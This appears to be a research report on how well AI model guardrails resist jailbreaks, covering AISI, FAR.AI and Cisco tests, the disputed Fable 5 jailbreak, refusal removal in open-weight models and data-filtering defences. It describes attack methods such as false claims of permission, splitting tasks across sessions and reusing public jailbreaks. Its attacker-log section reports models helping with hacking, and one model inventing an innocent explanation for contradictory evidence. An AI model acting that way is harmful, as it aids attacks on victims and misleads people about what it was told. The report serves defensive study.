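Many published tests target a model without the filters it has in a product. In Anthropic's 2025 test, classifiers stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that worked on the safety-tuned model alone. Hong and colleagues found that even a crude filter, which replaced answers containing listed phrases, reduced the average attack success rate on six hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%. But it cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points. A filter that blocked everything would reduce the attack success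 rate to zero, so the rate means little without a measure of false positives.

Access matters because an attacker with the weights can use a model's internal calculations to guide the search for a jailbreak. In Hong and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, four attacks of this kind succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the 16 that needed only ordinary access. On Qwen3-8B the order was reversed, at 31% and 44%. Anyone with the weights can use all 20 attacks, so the lower average doesn't mean that access made Qwen safer. The averages depend on which attacks the researchers selected, and a real attacker would choose whatever worked.

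The success rate also depends on the attacker's other tools. One attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 27% or 61% of the time, depending on which language model helped write the prompts. All of these tests used single prompts, so they don't cover long conversations or the removal of refusals by fine-tuning.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what appeared to be the model's system prompt.

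Anthropic replied that its separate classifiers had worked, and that getting past a refusal, a known weakness of nearly all language models, did not count. The company said Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained general information already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous material.

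Others sided with Pliny. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributed the disagreement to differing definitions. Researchers often call any method that produces restricted output a jailbreak, even if it is unreliable, while companies tend to require a complete and reliable bypass.

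Anthropic's standard is stricter than StrongREJECT's. The answers to StrongREJECT's questions are easy to find online, so a jailbreak could get full marks without giving anyone new information. Anthropic would not count such an answer as meaningful help, and its draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools.

Anthropic's distinction between refusals and classifiers is important for judging danger, but the classifiers do not cover every subject on Pliny's list. Refusals are the main protection against psychological manipulation, and their weakness is no less serious for being well known. If Fable 5 wrote even one of the forbidden answers, Pliny had a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but that would not show that the classifiers had failed or that the answer was useful to a criminal.

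A count from 0DIN, a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI systems, is also ambiguous. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline suggests that Anthropic's defences had improved, although the suspension of Fable 5 cut the test short. Hall does not define "worked", so the 11 may include techniques that only got past a refusal.

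Pliny's screenshots could prove that a jailbreak existed, but not how often it worked or how good the answers were. Anthropic had the logs, but it also had a stake in the outcome. Daily Security Review noted that no outsider could verify either account at the time. An independent check would need the full conversations, a record of which model wrote each answer, and specialists to compare the answers with those Mythos 5 gives when asked directly.

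## How hard are the best-defended models to break?

The best-defended models of 2026 withstand low-effort attacks built from known techniques. But experts with inside knowledge of the guardrails have broken one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, within hours. Strong protection covers only a few dangerous subjects, and several leading models lack it.

### How AISI measures resistance

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose guardrails it had tested. It therefore compares guardrails by how long an expert needs to find one. To count as universal, a jailbreak must get the model to comply with most of a set of requests it was trained to refuse, without making its answers much less accurate.

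For biological misuse, the time rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two systems released six months apart. AISI credits extra layers of protection, including classifiers and training that teaches models to reason about safety rules. It says companies have also become faster at finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies (2025) called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who attacks and what tools they built beforehand. Davies said that AISI's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress, so the second system probably faced a better-equipped attacker, and the fortyfold figure may understate the improvement. But the attack on the first system used a weakness that was already public, and it might have taken much longer than 10 minutes if the developer had fixed that one flaw.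 Two systems are also too few to establish a trend.

### Differences between subjects, companies and kinds of access

The same model can be hard to break on one subject and easy on another. AISI needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies build some monitors to cover only one subject. AISI also says that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without hindering ordinary users. According to Davies, this unevenness is why a developer can report that a new model is robust while people on social media are already posting its toxic answers.

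The difficulty varies almost as much between companies. AISI took about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's recent model on biological misuse, and about 5 hours to jailbreak another's. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much each company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its models it chooses to protect.

Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. But AISI broke some poorly defended hosted models about as quickly as open-weight ones. Keeping the weights private makes strong guardrails possible, but the company still has to build them.

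### Do more capable models resist better?

Some people had expected jailbreaks to stop working once models were clever enough to recognise what an attacker was doing. AISI tested this idea with data from a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked models in many different situations. It compared each model's resistance to a selection of the contest's attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A straight line fitted to the results had an R² of 0.097, where

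R² = 1 − (variation left over around the line) ÷ (total variation)

A model's GPQA score therefore accounted for just under 10% of the differences in resistance, a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

A low R² means that capability is a poor guide to how well a particular model will resist attack. Capability may still have some effect, since Davies noted that the more capable models tended to do slightly better, but this could also be because the companies that make them may spend the most on guardrails. A public contest depends less than AISI's timed tests on the habits of a few experts. However, this one measured the average success of individual attacks over many kinds of request, so a model with excellent protection only on biology could still have scored badly.

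AISI warns that greater capability can even help an attacker, if the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not.

### A model that refused every direct request

A model can refuse every direct request for harmful help and still be easy to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every request. They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every category.

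The attacks took roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes of human effort and required no expertise in machine learning. The quickest used a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbreak tax (the loss of ability caused by a jailbreak) was almost zero in biology, chemistry and coding.

The three researchers work for FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which ran the test as part of its own programme of checking new models. They attacked DeepSeek's official hosted service, not a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek could have put a filter in front of the model, or at least blocked a jailbreak that was already public. The result is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than of the limits of current defences.

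### Cisco's tests of long conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for their employer, Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also attacked each model about 466 times in conversations where the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

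| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Persistence helped attackers against most of these models, but not against Amazon's. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about equally safe on single prompts, but attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate against Grok. Success rates varied much more by model than by the attacker's approach. The averages for five broad types of conversation ranged only from 20% to 30%, but within each type, the weakest and strongest models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

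Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that products add. They chose many of their prompts because they were known to work, and the requests covered hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as well as violence. The 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore measures its refusals on a deliberately difficult mixture of subjects, not how often someone could get weapons instructions past Anthropic's classifiers.

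News coverage blurred this point. In July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It also gave success rates of 8% to 88% for 15 models. Those figures match the range in Conley and Chang's May report, which covers many kinds of harm, so they are not success rates for questions about biological weapons. The five-turn demonstration is still worrying, but it shows only that such a conversation can succeed, not how often.

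### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI later compared four hosted models under identical conditions by estimating the money, rather than the time, needed to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically recombines parts of known jailbreaks. FAR.AI used the toolkit to send several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one with the toolkit.

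Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attack that worked in every area cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for these two models, some using components from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one existed.

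The gap between the models is more informative than the dollar amounts. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and the estimates assume an attacker who does little more than run the toolkit. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is also limited by the amount of testing, so a model with that figure might break at $15,000 or only at a much higher amount.

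FAR.AI argues that these models are collectively only as secure as the weakest one, because an attacker refused by one model will try another. This is convincing when the weaker model can do the harmful task. But when the best-defended model is also much better at the task, its guardrails still deny the attacker help that the other models can't provide.

### Experts with inside access

AISI had much more success against OpenAI's cybersecurity guardrails than FAR.AI did. It needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6's predecessor, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was stronger.

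OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on the newer model, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, with little apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

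FAR.AI published its result for the same model less than three weeks after the system card, and found no universal jailbreak. The two findings are compatible because the attackers had very different advantages. AISI's experts could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and each classifier's verdict in real time. Someone attacking the public product sees little more than whether an answer arrives. FAR.AI's toolkit automatically recombined popular techniques. OpenAI had also worked on the weaknesses AISI found by the time the model launched.

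Companies give testers inside access because it exposes weaknesses faster. For tests of its biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models and switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others separately. AISI's times therefore don't measure how long an outsider would need. They better indicate what a patient attacker might eventually work out, or what one might do with an employee's help.

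OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, looking for universal jailbreaks automatically. That is equivalent to running one such chip for about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
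| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The jailbroken model kept almost all of its ability, so nearly all the protection came from the outer safeguards. The final 0% applies only to the attack OpenAI had just studied and fixed. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model for more than a month at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI says that before launch it had dealt with everything they found.

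Cybersecurity may be harder to guard than biology, even at a company that invests in both. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology material in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but only 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity material. The examples for the two subjects differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they fit AISI's view that subjects with many legitimate uses are harder to protect.

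### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Fable 5 has produced the strongest test result for any guardrail so far. Anthropic reports that its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines here as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model.

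AISI's 7 hours is the time one expert needed to succeed, whereas Anthropic's thousands of hours are the combined time of many people who failed, some of whom presumably tried the same ideas. The two figures therefore don't show that Fable 5 is hundreds of times harder to break. AISI spent only a short time on its share of the work and had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with the same small chance of finding one each hour. If finding one takes 1,000 hours on average, they have about a 5% chance of finding nothing. If it takes 3,000 hours, that chance is 37%. A failed search of this length therefore makes it unlikely that a jailbreak is easy to find, but ten experts working full time might still find one in about two months. In real searches, the chance of success varies more than this, because one new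 idea can help more than a thousand hours of repeating old ones.

Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and suspects that no company can currently make a model immune. In February 2026, four months before Fable 5's release, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time.

Anthropic published its account of the testing while it was contesting the order to suspend Fable 5, so it had a strong incentive to present the safeguards favourably. FAR.AI's later test is useful support because Anthropic did not run it, but it would have missed any weakness that only a skilled human attacker could find. The narrow jailbreak that led to the order does not contradict either result, since both concern universal jailbreaks.

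### The newest models

Most of the published evidence on the guardrails of OpenAI's next generation of models comes from the company and from testers it chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that both unlocked behaviour the company's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well. Jailbreaks that fell short of this standard may still have existed. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them before continuing to test.

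Astra's own refusals have improved a great deal. OpenAI found that it refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. For the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, for instance, other AI models wrote prompts specifically to beat GPT models, which OpenAI says partly explains why the older ones did badly. A test in which automated attackers adapted over a whole conversation provides better evidence. Astra also did better there, even though OpenAI had kept those attackers out of its training.

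SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested how well Astra's biology safeguards separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The test measures which requests the safeguards cover, but not how long they would hold against a determined attacker, who would try to disguise the request.

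AISI has tested Astra repeatedly, but its published results concern what the model can or will do without its full guardrails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with the cyber classifiers off, because AISI wanted to know what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Both models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had designed without any deliberate way in, which makes it more important that the guardrails hold.

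AISI's list of red-team publications up to 23 November includes no test of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at opposite ends of FAR.AI's comparison in July, but neither result necessarily applies to that model's successor. Each model needs its own probes, and a developer that was behind in July may since have added the defences its competitors already use.

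## What happens to guardrails when users hold the weights?

Most of the protections that made Fable 5 hard to jailbreak, including its classifiers and monitoring, ran on Anthropic's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Users can run the model without any filter the developer supplies, and they can alter the refusals trained into the weights.

### How easily refusals come off

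AISI found that removing a model's refusals takes few resources. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusal removal on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, using nine kinds of tampering. They used StrongREJECT to score the answers to harmful requests on a scale of 0 to 1. Some tampering damages a model so badly that its answers are useless even when it complies, so they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a general knowledge test.

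Every model scored above 0.74 under the tampering that worked best on it. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version 0.83, so the larger model was no better protected. These scores show that the altered models would answer, but not that they contained dangerous knowledge, because StrongREJECT's questions are easy to answer from the web.

The developer also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Davies said in December 2025 that AISI had seen "much, much less progress" on protecting models when attackers can change the weights.

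### How many altered models circulate

Anyone can download thousands of models whose safety training has been deliberately undone so that they no longer refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 that users published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Users also published 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original, in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers.

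People published about 89 new altered models a month until a tool that automated the work came into use in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. But most of these models are far weaker than the best hosted ones. About 41% of the models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop.

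Deleting an altered model from Hugging Face does little to stop it circulating once others have copied it. One account that had published 936 of the repackaged copies disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models still circulate elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so acting against them would affect the supply more than pursuing the original makers, though it would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

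These counts are approximate because 10a Labs had a language model sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues used a different method and found 11,598 altered models by spring 2025, about as many as 10a Labs found a year later with copies included. Altered models may also still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj (2025), whose study 10a Labs cites, found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

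Lin and colleagues also report an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, which implies about 180 million downloads in total. For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. One user or automated system can download the same model many times, so neither total is a count of people. The tenth most popular altered model had over 2.5 million downloads, so most of the others probably had far fewer than the average.

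### Fine-tuning on the company's servers

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API never receive its weights. They upload examples, such as a few thousand of their own support emails, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them.

A company that lets users fine-tune a model on its own service keeps more control than one that releases the weights. It can screen the training examples, add others that reinforce refusals, and test or repair the finished model. It can also keep monitoring the customised model with its classifiers and logs. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning only work where a provider controls the process.

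Screening the examples is not enough, however. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned to misbehave from training data that had passed a provider's checks. A filter that checks examples one at a time can miss their combined effect.

Customers can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning compromises safety even when users do not intend it to. In later experiments by Hossain and colleagues, models fine-tuned on harmless data became more willing to answer harmful requests and lost very little ability. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Accidental damage is smaller, but it affects customers who have no reason to look for it. A likely cause is that safety tuning is shallow.

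A developer's safety tests therefore don't necessarily apply to a customer's fine-tuned version, and someone has to test that version again. A hosting company can do this for every customer, but nobody can do it for all the businesses that fine-tune downloaded models on their own machines.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. During safety tuning, a method called TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the same fine-tuning would be less effective. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects so that even if the model stops refusing, its answers on those subjects are of little use.

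Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences of this general kind to three models each, and none withstood the full range of tampering without the model losing much of its ability. Four of the seven changed the average score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two models that already had safety tuning. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version of Llama 3 released by TAR's inventors did somewhat better, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But it scored only about 0.18 for general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model, so some of its apparent safety may be due to reduced ability.

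The defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. After some adjustment, one of them reduced the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. They may therefore help against accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but a determined attacker would use a stronger attack.

These defences have often proved weaker than first reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often reported that the defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

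### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If developers keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge, which is much more work than removing its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. About 92% of the documents passed a keyword filter. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored those it labeled harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

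O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer worked 46% of the time. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that did not show the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

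The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. Even the fairly harmless set of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

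Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about a paper when they also received its abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. An attacker who already has the right documents can read them without a model, which limits how much this weakness matters. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent toxic language, which takes no specialist knowledge. It would probably be harder to apply to cybersecurity than to virology, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

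More recently, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is still very small. The filtered models could also still learn to refuse medical questions, which had been in doubt because a model might need to know something about a subject to recognise what to refuse.

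Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by also training against the unwanted knowledge. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker would need 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring its predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage was about twentyfold, but it was only threefold for a model a ninth as large.

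Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pre-training data, and far less than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The difference probably comes mostly from the tests, since a model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing much faster than it can learn to answer hard questions. The result is good evidence that suppression adds protection beyond filtering, but not that either would stop a well-funded attacker.

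### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI assumed that people would alter its two open-weight gpt-oss models, and before releasing them in August 2025 it tried to find out how dangerous an altered copy could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

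Playing this attacker, they first removed the larger model's refusals. The model then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. They compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

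The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available. The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused cybersecurity tasks, and it mostly failed them for general reasons such as managing its time badly. Neither the original nor the altered model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

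OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released the models.

This was a much better test than the usual one, which measures how often the released version refuses and so reveals little about an altered copy. But Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and gave the model only simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of it. They also did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with them.

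The study also suggests that partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text, which may be why their results were so different.

### The adaptation buffer

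Guardrails on hosted models can delay misuse even if open-weight models eventually become just as capable. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when defenders learn of or anticipate a new capability and ends when malicious users can get it cheaply. In the meantime, companies can fix vulnerable software and governments can prepare.

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In December 2025 AISI put the gap at four months on general benchmarks and eight months on a measure of how long a task models can complete. Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months from January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry put the lag in cybersecurity in October at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far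 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because developers can tune their models to those tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

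A buffer of a few months is more useful against some threats than others. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, but developing a vaccine or tightening controls on laboratories can take years. Even in software, defenders can have little time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in Barry's comparison, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

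The buffer also depends on the guardrails of hosted models. If someone published a universal jailbreak for the best hosted model and the developer could not block it quickly, attackers would not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

### The dispute over openness

The main argument against releasing the most capable models openly is that nobody can reverse the decision. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, points out that a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone when the US government objected to it. But if an open-weight model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, perhaps because someone has found a better way to train it, the developer can only warn people.

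Supporters of openness say it helps research. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that no hosted service allows, and much of what is known about the weaknesses of safety tuning comes from such work. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the weights to run their tests. AISI also credits openness with encouraging competition and independent scrutiny.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. The suspension of Fable 5 cut off all of Anthropic's customers, but a business running a downloaded model could have carried on.

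A third argument is that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, after it found that another open-weight model already did about as well on most biology tests. The argument also applies between countries. According to 10a Labs, models from Chinese developers have been the starting point for about half of new altered models and copies since spring 2025, so an American company would not cut off the supply by keeping its weights private.

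Each release in a long series can add very little risk, yet the total increase can be large. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Low added risk is a good reason to allow the release of a model that only catches up with others, but a developer whose model is clearly ahead of every other open one can't rely on that argument and needs evidence of what an altered copy could do. OpenAI's evidence was reassuring in 2025 because the altered gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3. With a lag of less than a year, the best open-weight models have almost certainly overtaken o3 since then, so the same comparison would no longer justify releasing them.

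## What are bypassed models used for?

The best-documented harmful use of bypassed models is hacking. Criminals and state-linked groups have got hosted models to write malware, look for software flaws and sort stolen data. Most of the evidence comes from logs that attackers exposed by mistake and from reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about accounts they have closed. This evidence also shows that a good deal of harm requires no bypass, because the model has no reason to refuse the requests involved.

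### Logs from attackers' machines

AI coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a record of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected such records from attackers' machines and analyzed them in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, published on 4 August 2026. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the attackers had carelessly exposed the files online (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Some of the attackers were writing malicious software, others were expanding fraud or hacking operations they already ran, and many were looking for vulnerabilities, with or without permission.

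Cisco Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They said that they owned the target, or that the work was for a bug bounty (a programme that pays people to report flaws) or a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers break into practice systems. Some also split a risky job across several sessions. Talos found no elaborate encodings or similar technical tricks.

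Falsely claiming permission can also jailbreak a model, and it takes no skill with language models, so professional hackers who know nothing about jailbreaking are less unusual than the research literature suggests. The claim works because penetration testers make the same requests honestly and the model can't check who owns a server. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models "have to actually support people that do vulnerability research for a living".

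Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the same pretext. A China-linked attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, got useful answers, and kept using the story for phishing and other tasks. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* similarly reports that the firm OpenAnalysis recovered from a compromised server over 1,000 agent sessions in which an attacker had presented real break-ins as authorised testing.

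### Refusals that came late or moved the attacker elsewhere

The models in the Talos logs sometimes refused. One operator wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses to see which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own website, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

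In another case, a novice got a model to write tools for flooding a target with traffic by saying they were testing the defences of a home network. The novice appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to resist once the requests made the real purpose obvious, but by then it had supplied the basic tools. Its later refusals still hindered the novice, who could not fix problems without the model and had to argue for each repair.

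A Spanish-speaking attacker looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram met firmer resistance from a safety-tuned model and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied an app's database, which held records on more than 1,300 users. The refusal delayed the attacker but did not protect the victims, because the uncensored model was good enough.

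The attackers' results depended heavily on their existing knowledge. Cisco Talos found that novices ended up with crude tools they could not improve, while experts built systems that kept finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. A French-speaking operator fell between these extremes, using AI to turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The system's target list held 9,180 hosts, and the files Talos recovered came from 54 of them. No conversations with the model survived, so nobody can tell whether it ever refused.

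### Three cases from the companies' reports

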